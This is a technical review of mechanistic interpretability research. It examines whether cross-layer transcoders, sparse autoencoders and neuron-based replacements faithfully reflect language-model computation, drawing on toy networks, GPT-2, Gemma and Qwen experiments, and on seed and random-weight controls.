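Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. Given enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and each writes the correct values of $e$ through $h$ and the final answer $i$. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. One feature is active on each true input, and two or three are active on each false one.

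This is a lookup table, and its first four entries look much like datapoint features. In the network, $i$ depends entirely on the results of layer 0, but anyone who took the table as a description of the network would conclude that $i$ comes straight from the inputs.

Per-layer transcoders also achieved perfect reconstruction on the same network, but they recovered the second step. In layer 1, the transcoder's encoder had nonzero weights only for $e$ to $h$, and its features fired only on the true inputs. Per-layer transcoders can't skip the second step as the CLT did, because their layer-0 features can't write to the output of layer 1.

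The CLT took this shortcut while matching the original's state after every layer, so the constraint that Olah described was not enough here.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

The reason lies in how the sparsity penalty treats a feature that writes to several layers. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature with activation $z$ adds

$$\lambda \tanh\big(s\,\|w\|\,z\big), \qquad w = [\,w^{1};\, w^{2};\, \ldots;\, w^{N}\,]$$

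to the loss. Here $s$ is a constant, and $w$ is a single long vector made by joining the feature's decoder vectors for all $N$ layers that it writes to. The length of $w$ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. If each part has length 1, then

$$\|w\| = \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

Penalizing each decoder vector separately would instead give $1 + 1 + \cdots + 1 = N$. A feature that writes to four layers therefore has a norm of 2 in the penalty, whereas separate norms would add up to 4. Without the tanh, extending an active feature from one layer to four would add 1 to the penalty, while activating a new feature at each of the three later layers would add 3.

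Because the tanh flattens out, it further favors one feature that writes to several layers over separate features that write to one layer each. With $s$ and $z$ both equal to 1, the penalty is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ for a feature that writes to one layer and $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ for a feature that writes to four. Four separate features have a total penalty of about 3.05. Some CLTs instead use a TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero. Under that rule, a feature's extra decoders don't count toward the fixed number.

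The size of the dictionary limits the shortcut, because a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing. For example, an AND of ten XORs takes 21 neurons in two steps, but it is true for 1,024 different inputs, and the shortcut would need a lookup table with a feature for each. The penalty applies only to active features, however, and only one of those 1,024 would be active on any true input. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible for much of what a language model does.

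The sparsity penalty only partly explains the toy example. The neuron in layer 1 is active on 4 of the 16 inputs, so skipping it reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.25. But the network's own neurons are sparser than the CLT's lookup table, with an average of 1.25 active per input (1 in layer 0 and 0.25 in layer 1), compared with about two CLT features. The penalty therefore explains why the CLT would drop layer 1 once its layer-0 features could already tell the true inputs apart, but not why it learned those features instead of copies of the neurons. One possible reason is that Lange and colleagues standardized the activations before training, which changes which target values are zero.

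### How much of this happens in language models

For a language model there is no known mechanism to compare with, so Lange and colleagues looked for signs that CLTs shift work into early layers. They trained a CLT on GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer OpenAI model, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer. For comparison, they trained per-layer transcoders together on the same data, summing their losses so that these too could spread their active features unevenly across layers.

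Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. Since the training was otherwise matched, the difference probably comes from letting features write across layers rather than from GPT-2's early activations being harder to reconstruct.

The effect looks weaker in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, using 3.2 billion tokens. Their method keeps 360 features active per token and lets training divide them among the layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 features, more than one would expect for a layer that is easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the extra decoders, which don't count toward the 360 features. But the allocation peaked at 14.4 features in layer 16, close to where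 reconstruction is hardest. A CLT with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK peaked in the same layer.

In Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the last layers received very few features of their own, down to 0.9 in layer 36, partly because features from earlier layers reconstruct their outputs. A CLT that skips the model's steps would produce this pattern, but so would one that correctly represents a feature persisting across layers. Zhuo and colleagues did not train per-layer transcoders for comparison, so their results don't measure how much computation the CLT moved to earlier layers.

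Lange and colleagues' second test used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, with a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders that other researchers had trained. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. They added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With the per-layer transcoders, the running total grew in a roughly straight line from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1.

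The number of prompts involved is unclear. Lange and colleagues give 60 in the method description and 45 in the plot's caption, without explaining the difference. They divided the prompts equally among memorized passages, hand-written prompts and random sentences from the internet, but both numbers are divisible by three. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they give no number and still call the evidence from language models preliminary.

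I would expect some of this contrast even from a faithful CLT.

The plot credits each feature to the layer it reads from, even if the feature writes mostly to layers about twenty layers later. A CLT that correctly merged a persistent feature into one early copy would therefore also shift credit to the early layers. The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled because the two kinds of proxy had matched training.

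CLT graphs also have shorter paths from the prompt to the output. Ameisen and colleagues report an average length of 2.3 steps for a CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. They consider this mainly an advantage, because shorter paths are easier to read and have fewer places where a missing feature can break the chain.

Shorter paths also improve a common score for these graphs. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output through features alone, without passing through reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues list scores of 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. But the *completeness score*, which measures the features' share of influence one step at a time, was almost the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78. At those rates, about 60% of the influence would get through the CLT's 2.3 steps, and about 40% would get through the per-layer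 transcoders' 3.7. This calculation is rough, since the path lengths and the scores may come from different prompts, but it suggests that shorter paths could account for most of the CLT's lead. A proxy would get the same benefit if its paths were shorter because it skipped steps that the model takes.

### Two explanations of a memorized license

The MIT license, which accompanies much free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B has memorized the license and predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues compared the explanations of this prediction obtained from the two kinds of proxy.

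The per-layer transcoders have two important groups of features in late layers. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, including "build" and "bake". The two groups pick out "sell" only in combination. On this account, the model applies its general knowledge of grammar to the license, and memorization adds a correction.

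The CLT also has a feature for "sell" words and one that fires at the commas in this particular list. These connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or fire almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense group. Based on the CLT, the model appears to have memorized the text.

To check that the present-tense features weren't specific to the license, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired in the expected places on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the controls, so they are selective but miss many lists. When Lange and colleagues suppressed the features in Gemma by setting them to −0.7 times their usual strength, the prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". On a license they had made up, the same intervention moved the predictions toward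 words like "publishing" and "printing".

The steering result is the strongest evidence because it comes from the original model. It shows that Gemma's output depends on this direction, both in text it has memorized and in text it can't have seen. A CLT graph that contains nothing like this direction is probably incomplete. But the result does not show that Gemma computes the present-tense feature in the way the per-layer transcoders suggest.

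One commenter thought the case showed only that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that missing middle-layer features is the problem, and that the sparsity penalty makes it systematic. One license is not enough evidence to tell whether it is systematic, and he said his group was working on more cases. He also said that CLTs do badly on memorized sequences, which the group could not explain. If CLTs tend to become lookup tables, memorized text should be the easiest for them to reproduce.

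There is little other evidence from real models. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a CLT to study how GPT-2 makes greater-than comparisons, which earlier researchers had worked out by other means. The CLT revealed interesting structure, but the results are only weak evidence that different kinds of proxy may break a mechanism down differently.

### Does it matter if the shorter account works?

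Another objection to the toy example is that a single layer could compute the same Boolean function, so a one-layer account may be good enough. Lange answers that the network he built has two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, which even perfect reconstruction on every input doesn't do.

A second commenter wanted to see the CLT fail on new inputs, arguing that an unfaithful proxy matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about the model's behavior on unfamiliar data. The commenter suggested inputs other than +1 and −1 as an easy test. Lange agreed that the test was interesting but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two different mechanisms can produce the same output for every input.

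The toy network itself can illustrate his point. Suppose that four features, written by hand for this illustration, compute the final answer directly from the inputs:

$$i' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a+b+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a+b-c+d-3)$$

On each of the four true inputs, one term is 1 and the others are 0. On all other inputs, every term is 0. The formulas $i'$ and $i$ also agree for every combination of values between −1 and +1, including fractions. In this range, the differences $a-b$ and $c-d$ can't exceed 2 in size, so both formulas give a positive answer only when the two sizes add up to more than 3, and that answer is the same for both. The commenter's test would therefore find no error in this range, but it would find one at $a = 2$, $b = -1$, $c = d = 1$, where the original gives 1 and the lookup table gives 0.

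Even within that range, the two accounts predict different results for an intervention. Setting $e$ through $h$ to zero before layer 1 reads them makes $i$ zero in the original, but the lookup table predicts no change. You can use either account to predict outputs on ordinary inputs, but you need the faithful one to edit the model or check whether it carries out an intermediate step.

It is harder to rule out that the per-layer transcoders, rather than the CLT, are wrong about Gemma. Olah's transcoder added a false feature even though it covered only one layer. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma may use a shallow lookup for the license. If so, the CLT is right and the per-layer transcoders add intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't take.

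Ameisen and colleagues perturbed an original model and its replacements in the same way and compared the effects. Neither the CLT nor per-layer transcoders were clearly better. The changes in both matched the direction of the changes in the original about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer later, but the errors of the largest ones grew slightly faster over several layers. These results are averages over many perturbations, so a CLT could do well on them and still skip a step that matters on a particular prompt.

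### Separating a spread-out feature from a second step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) merge layers because several consecutive layers may contribute to the same feature, each adding a little in the same direction, as if they were one wide MLP. Researchers call this *cross-layer superposition*, and a single CLT feature is a fair description of it. In a multi-step circuit, by contrast, a later layer transforms what an earlier layer computed into something else.

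We can't tell from the decoder vectors alone which of these is happening. *fmxcoders* studies crosscoders, a related kind of dictionary trained on several layers together. Their decoder norms were spread evenly across layers, yet on average only one or two layers effectively drove each feature's activation.

Lange and colleagues suggest first comparing the directions in which the two layers write. If the earlier layer writes in a direction largely orthogonal to the later layer's output, it isn't just contributing to the same feature. In the toy network, $e$ to $h$ have different directions from $i$. To find out whether the later layer depends on the earlier result, researchers then have to ablate the earlier layer's output from the later layer's input only, leaving it in place elsewhere, and check whether the behavior persists.

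On the true input above, layer 1 would then read 0 in place of $e$ and $h$, and $i$ would fall from 1 to 0, so the network has a real second step. In a different network, each layer might read $a$ to $d$ directly and add 0.5 to $i$. There, $i$ would still reach 1 if layer 1 were blocked from reading the earlier layer's output. Ablating the layer-1 neuron alone can't distinguish the two networks, because it would lower $i$ in both.

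The handoff test is easy in the toy network because every value has its own direction. In a language model, researchers first have to find the intermediate feature's direction, often with another proxy, and other layers may compensate for the feature's removal. Lange and colleagues report the test only for the toy network.

Some cases fall in between. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a later layer may have to read an earlier feature and write more of it to keep it from becoming relatively too small. Blocking this amplification would weaken the feature without removing it. Whether a CLT should merge such a chain depends on what the researcher wants to know.

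A hidden step can also distort steering experiments. For example, when the toy network runs on (+1, +1, +1, +1), $e$ to $i$ are all 0. Adding the layer-0 output of the CLT feature for (+1, −1, −1, +1) sets $e$ and $h$ to 1, which makes the network's own layer-1 neuron output 1. Adding the feature's layer-1 output as well brings $i$ to 2, twice the correct value.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting by calculating the altered MLP outputs once and holding them fixed up to a chosen layer. But this partly or wholly overwrites any effect that one of those layers has on the next, so a CLT could pass this kind of experiment while hiding a step within the fixed range.

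### Possible remedies

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to penalize each decoder vector's norm separately, so that the penalty for writing to four layers is 4 instead of 2. They had not trained a CLT this way, but a commenter who tried it informally on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The decoder norms also varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

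The tanh may be part of the reason. In the earlier example, the change raises the penalty on a four-layer feature from $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ to $\tanh(4) \approx 1.00$, still far below the 3.05 for four separate features. Taking the tanh of each norm separately and adding the results would make the two penalties equal in that example, but nobody seems to have reported trying this.

Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would block the longest shortcuts. Training would also take much less compute, because a full CLT for an 80-layer model needs 3,240 decoder matrices, while one that limits each feature to five layers needs at most 400. The limit would not have helped in the toy network, where the CLT skipped a step between neighboring layers, and it would split up features that really persist through the whole model.

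Researchers could also discourage large differences in the number of active features between layers, but a layer that does very little might then get features it doesn't need. In experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, fixing the number made reconstruction only slightly worse. A CLT that had to activate exactly ten features in every layer left 27.64% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.07% when the allocation was learned during training. They did not test whether the features in the later layers were any more faithful.

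Finally, Lange and colleagues suggest rewarding features whose activations follow those of the original neurons in each layer. This is their only proposal that would make the training loss depend on what happens inside the original MLPs, and they have not tested it.

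## How much of a trained dictionary reflects the language model it was trained on?

Olah could show that his transcoder was wrong because he had built the original network himself, and so could Lange and colleagues with their CLT. Nobody can check a language model's dictionary this way, so researchers use controls instead. They can change something that should matter, such as the model's weights, and check whether the dictionary gets worse, or change something that shouldn't, such as the random numbers that the proxy's training starts from, and check whether the dictionary stays the same. They can also compare features with the model's own neurons, or train proxies on data whose true features they know.

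### Random weights

Replacing a language model's weights with random numbers erases everything the model has learned. If a dictionary's scores measure how well it captures what the model learned, they should fall sharply after this replacement. If they stay high, something else must be producing them. A sharp fall would show only that the scores depend on training, not that any particular feature is right.

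Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test with SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the models in several ways. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. In a third, they used Pythia's published weights from before the first training step. They also included a control that was meant to fail, a trained model that received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

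They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored them automatically. A language model read texts that activated a feature and wrote a short description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether tokens highlighted in other texts had activated the feature. A high score means the description predicts when the feature activates.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier study that found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. Reconstruction measures for the trained and randomized models also tended to be closer to each other than to those for the control.

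An untrained network can have interpretable features because text itself has structure. Each token has its own embedding, even if the embedding is random, and the residual stream carries it forward through the layers. An SAE can therefore find a direction for the token "bank" in an untrained network, and a language model can easily describe that feature. Random layers may also make their inputs look sparser than they were. Heap and colleagues saw signs of this in toy networks but left open how much it contributes in transformers.

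The untrained network does carry the identity of its tokens, so I don't think such a feature is false. But a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. A result is evidence for a hypothesis only if it would be less likely were the hypothesis false, and here the scores are about the same whether or not the network was trained.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomized networks when they measured the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as you would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was usually lower and did not show this rise. So SAEs on trained models do seem to find something extra that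 the average interpretability score doesn't measure. But high entropy doesn't prove abstraction, because the control with inconsistent embeddings had high entropy too.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and other models under several restrictions. In one version, the directions that features write stayed fixed at random values. In another, the directions that features detect stayed fixed instead, so training could adjust only the features' thresholds and what they write. In a "soft-frozen" version, the written directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual tests can show whether an SAE has found the model's features, these restricted SAEs should score much worse than fully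 trained ones.

The soft-frozen version did almost as well as a normal SAE. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. It also matched the normal SAE on an editing test, in which swapping features should change the model's output to place Paris in Japan without changing its output about the language spoken there. The other two versions explained only about 60% of the variance and scored roughly 0.6 on the editing test, where the normal SAE scored a little over 0.7. But even with random written directions, the best single feature could predict a label such as the sentiment of a review about as accurately as in a normal SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a label by chance.

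The soft-frozen result is better evidence that the tests are lenient than that SAEs learn nothing. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. This leaves room for a good deal of learning, and the directions that features detect could change completely. Korznikov and colleagues also present the result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs as such. They did not try the experiment on transcoders.

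### Random seeds

A proxy's weights start as random numbers set by the seed. The original model is the same for every seed, so if two runs learn different features, the model alone cannot have determined those features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed and found that they learned mostly different features.

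Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the comparison with TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature that matched it with a cosine above 0.7, both in the direction it detects and in the direction it writes. In dictionaries of 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, or about 30%. In dictionaries of one million, about 22,000 did, or 2%. The larger dictionaries had about 32 times as many features, but only slightly more than twice as many recurring ones.

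The figure of 22,000 is close to 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in that MLP. (Each neuron counts twice because its output in this model can be positive or negative, and the two usually mean different things.) The stable part of the dictionary might therefore just be a copy of the neurons. That possibility needs a direct check, because the similarity in size could also be a coincidence.

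### Features that copy neurons

The MLPs in Gemma are *gated*, which means that each neuron calculates two weighted sums of the input $x$ and multiplies them, after passing one through a smooth version of ReLU:

$$g = w_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\mathrm{up}} \cdot x, \qquad a = \sigma(g)\,u$$

When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, and the output is approximately

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big]$$

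A strongly positive output therefore requires a large $g+u$, and a strongly negative one requires a large $g-u$. So each neuron detects the direction $w_{\mathrm{gate}} + w_{\mathrm{up}}$ when its output is positive and $w_{\mathrm{gate}} - w_{\mathrm{up}}$ when its output is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two cases as separate units, which they call sign-split neurons.

They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if it closely matches one of these units both in what it detects and in what it writes, with a cosine cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the analysis. In a published transcoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 9% of the dictionary but 64% of all activations, because they fire far more often than other features. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the shares were 37% and 83%. Neuron features are usually much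 less common in early layers, but they can be uncommon in late layers too. In the later half of Qwen 3 1.7B, they accounted for only 14% of active features.

The counts for Gemma 3 4B show how far neuron features and stable features overlap:

| Dictionary size | Recur with another seed | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
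| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recur at every dictionary size. In the largest dictionary, only about 1% of the other features do, but there are so many of them that they make up just over half of the 22,000 stable features. So although the number of stable features is close to 20,480, they are not the same set as the neuron features.

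The results differ more for JumpReLU transcoders, which give each feature its own threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of features per token. In a dictionary of about 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred, and only 13,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 stable features don't correspond to any single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't yet explain them. This gap matters because the published Gemma 3 transcoders they studied are JumpReLU models.

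They also checked how far features had moved from their random starting directions. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the features that matched a neuron ended up nearly perpendicular to where they began, with a median cosine close to zero. The other features still had a median cosine of 0.48, and many had hardly moved. Part of what such a feature detects comes from the random start rather than from the model. The JumpReLU result, from a single run, was again weaker, because most of the features that ever fired had turned a long way whether or not they matched a neuron.

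These leftovers also make the seed test stricter than it looks. Suppose two runs learn exactly the same thing, but each feature keeps a cosine of $c$ with its own random start. Random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular, so the two features have a cosine of about $1 - c^2$ with each other. At $c = 0.48$ this is 0.77, which passes the cutoff. When $c$ is above about 0.55, the pair fails even though the learned parts are identical. In the TopK transcoder, the values of $c$ were spread almost evenly over the whole range, so a large share of features could fail for this reason alone.

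Starting the features at neuron directions, with a little noise added, gives a very different dictionary from starting them at random. The share of features whose detecting direction had a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron was 11% with a random start and 92% with a neuron start. This criterion is loose because it ignores what the features write. In a similar comparison that required a match in both detecting and writing, 69% of features still did not count as neuron features.

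The dictionary initialized with neurons reached the same loss as the randomly initialized one, and got there faster. This shows that two dictionaries can fit the same layer equally well and contain quite different features, so the training loss can't be used to decide which one to believe. The result isn't evidence that the model computes with neurons, because the researchers put the neurons in the dictionary themselves.

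### Matching the layer's derivatives

The Jacobian offers a comparison that doesn't depend on finding a matching neuron. Olah proposed it as a penalty during training, but it also works as a measurement afterwards. The *Jacobian alignment* is the cosine similarity between the transcoder's matrix of derivatives and the MLP's, with each matrix read as one long list of numbers. The transcoder's matrix is a sum with one term for each active feature:

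$$J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \sum_{f\ \mathrm{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

Here $e_f$ is the direction that feature $f$ detects, and $d_f$ is the direction it writes. Because the terms add up, researchers can measure the alignment of any group of features separately.

The alignment of about 0.3 reported earlier for Gemma 3 4B came almost entirely from neuron features. These features had the same alignment on their own, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the neurons themselves, keeping only as many on each token as the transcoder had active features. In late layers, the neurons' alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

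Olah's case of a concept spread over ten neurons shows how low a good transcoder might score. Suppose the neurons share the concept evenly, their input directions are perpendicular to one another, their output directions are too, and nothing else is active. A feature that detects the average of the ten input directions and writes the average of the ten output directions describes this concept correctly. Its alignment is only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, the same as that of a feature that copies just one of the ten neurons.

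So superposition could explain why the overall score is low. It doesn't obviously explain why the neuron features score so much higher than the rest, since in this example a concept shared among ten neurons is at no disadvantage. The result is evidence against the other features, but the score gives most weight to the neurons that respond most steeply at that moment. A feature could correctly describe a concept carried by neurons that respond less steeply and still add almost nothing to the score.

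The test is also limited to very small changes in the input. A feature that is off at a given input contributes nothing to the Jacobian there, even if a larger change would turn it on. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they measured only first-order faithfulness, not faithfulness under interventions.

They also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled a neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They think this suggests that the connections across layers are unfaithful. The result fits the concerns of Lange and colleagues, but a feature's failure to resemble a single neuron is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, particularly when the feature may represent computation spread across several layers.

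### Neurons as a replacement model

If so much of a transcoder is a copy of neurons, researchers could use the neurons directly. The neuron-based replacement from the first section keeps a few dozen of the most active neurons on each token and corrects their output with a linear map. It had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but worse reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in other models.

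This is probably because the two measures capture different mistakes. Setting thousands of weakly active neurons to zero removes many small contributions that together make up much of the layer's output. Reconstruction error includes all of these, but the later layers seem to make little use of them, so the KL divergence barely changes. A transcoder is trained to minimize squared error, so it uses some of its features to reproduce these small contributions anyway. When the researchers gave the neuron-based replacement an extra learned term computed directly from the layer's input, its reconstruction improved but its KL divergence did not.

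The linear map applies the same matrix to every input, so it can rotate and rescale the neurons' combined output but can't add a new rule for when to produce it. Rescaling may matter a lot in Gemma 3, which normalizes the output of each MLP. Once most neurons are removed, the normalization probably gives the remaining output the wrong scale, which would explain why the uncorrected version reconstructed the output so badly.

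This is a good result for neurons, even considering that the map's training objective includes KL divergence. The test shows that a few neurons carry most of what the model needs, but not that people can understand them.

### What transcoders find that neurons don't

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for concepts that transcoders capture better than neurons do. They started with 113 classification tasks, such as detecting a programming language or a toxic comment. On average, the best single neuron did at least as well as the best single transcoder feature in every model they tried. The tasks on which transcoders consistently did better involved detecting bigrams, or pairs of words.

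They therefore collected 1,500 common bigrams, such as "social security". For each one, they picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that detected it best, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, this text contained the bigram for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for practically none of the neurons. No single neuron is dedicated to "social security", but the neurons do carry the information together, since a probe that used eight of them could detect the bigrams almost perfectly.

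It's less clear that Gemma itself has such a unit. In Qwen 3 4B, one kind of transcoder had a matching feature for 21.7% of the bigrams. A plain TopK transcoder detected the bigrams about as accurately but had a matching feature for only 2.6% of them. Whether a dictionary contains bigram features therefore depends heavily on how researchers train it. Common phrases are also repeated inputs, and for that kind of input Olah's transcoder added a feature that the original network did not have.

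The case of "red" gives somewhat better support for transcoders. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to color words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". None is specific to the color, whereas one of the TopK transcoders had features that fired most strongly only on "red".

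These features' output directions are close to weighted sums of a few neurons' output directions. For one feature, combining four neurons gave a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron. So the feature isn't arbitrary, and it uses the activity of related neurons to detect when a neuron with several meanings is being used for a particular one. However, the published transcoder for the same layer showed only neuron features on this prompt, and the researchers say their evidence is weak that the model represents "red" this way.

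### Data with known features

All of these comparisons rely on the assumption that resemblance to the model's neurons, or agreement between seeds, is a sign of a true feature. A more direct test uses features that the researchers already know. If a proxy fails to find them, its good scores elsewhere don't show that it has found the features of a language model. Finding them is evidence that the proxy works on a language model only if that model is similar enough to the test.

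Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave their SAEs exactly 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so a perfect solution was available. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. Three other types of SAE found almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), even though they explained about two-thirds of the variance.

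They then made some directions much more common than others, as is true of concepts in real text. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE found 43% of the true directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A dictionary can therefore miss real features that are rare.

The exact percentages may not apply to language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder, because concepts occur together in ways that their data omitted. But directions should be easier to tell apart in a space with more dimensions, because they overlap less. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in the study's 100 dimensions and about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

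The *Sparse Transformer* testbed is itself a language model, with five layers, trained on short children's stories. In each layer, only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons can be active on a token, and the rest are set to zero. The MLP's output is therefore always a sum of at most eight known directions, each multiplied by a positive number, which is the structure SAEs assume. The neurons are also easy to interpret, with an average score of 0.866 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicts text about as accurately scored 0.605.

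In this model, the transcoder came closer to the true directions than the SAE did, with average cosines of 0.709 and 0.465. The best of 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24, so both proxies learned something, but neither recovered the neurons exactly. The SAE did worse even though its dictionary size and sparsity were right and its input was the same vector it had to reconstruct.

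The transcoder might have scored higher only because it had the same form as the MLP. To check this, the researchers changed the number of active features and tried two other ways of enforcing sparsity, so that the forms no longer matched. The transcoder's score for these directions was still at least 1.5 times the SAE's in every case. This is good evidence that imitating a computation identifies features better than rebuilding a vector does. But it comes from a small model that the researchers built to have sparse neurons, and an ordinary MLP may not have a single correct set of features.

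Another experiment with this model shows how judging features only by their resemblance to neurons could mislead researchers. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each of the original 8,192 neurons was represented mainly by about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron helped represent about 150 of the originals. If a transcoder trained on the dense layer perfectly recovered one of the original features, that feature would probably match no single dense neuron, so it would look like an artifact under the neuron-feature test.

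### Must an unstable feature be absent from the model?

A feature that appears with one seed but not another may be an artifact, but there are at least two ways it could be real.

One possible reason that features differ between runs is that the model represents something with several dimensions, and each run describes it with different axes. Suppose the model uses a three-dimensional space, and one dictionary has features for (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might have features for (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also perpendicular to one another. No feature in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so a test with a cutoff of 0.7 would count all six as unstable. Yet both dictionaries describe the same space, which the model does use. Shabalin and Piotrowski raise a related possibility, that unstable features cover different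 parts of a continuous curve or surface, but they have not tested it.

In this case, the model contains the space, but the dictionary determines the individual axes. A researcher could reasonably say that the model represents something in this space, but not that it has a unit for (2, 2, −1)/3.

The other possibility is that the model has more concepts than the dictionary can hold, and each training run finds a different subset. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that proxies can miss real units. They trained a new MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, with the same architecture and number of neurons. It left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but about 27% of the original neurons had no close match in it. A new MLP with a quarter as many neurons closely matched only a small share of the originals, and it reproduced the effects of some others by combining neurons that didn't resemble them.

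In the TopK transcoders, features became less stable as dictionaries grew. Excluding the neuron features, about 9% of features recurred in dictionaries of 32,000 and about 1% in dictionaries of one million. If limited room were the whole explanation for the instability, stability should have increased with size, because two large selections from the same stock overlap more than two small ones. The larger dictionaries may reach rarer concepts, of which there are far more to choose from. I think it's more likely that many of the extra features are arbitrary ways of reducing the remaining error, at least in this kind of transcoder.

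Instability is therefore a reason to doubt that the model has a particular feature as a unit, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Stability doesn't show that a feature comes from the model, because two runs also share their training data and sparsity penalty, and either could produce the same feature twice. Olah's datapoint feature would probably recur with every seed, because the repeated data point that causes it is the same in every run.

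## Do trained probes and verbal descriptions report the model's state or their own knowledge?

SAEs and transcoders can describe a model with the wrong features, but they start with no knowledge of the world. A probe, however, learns from labeled examples, and an activation verbalizer is a whole language model that already has extensive knowledge before it receives any activations. When either gives a correct answer, the answer may come from the original model's state or from what the proxy learned elsewhere.

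### What a probe learns on its own

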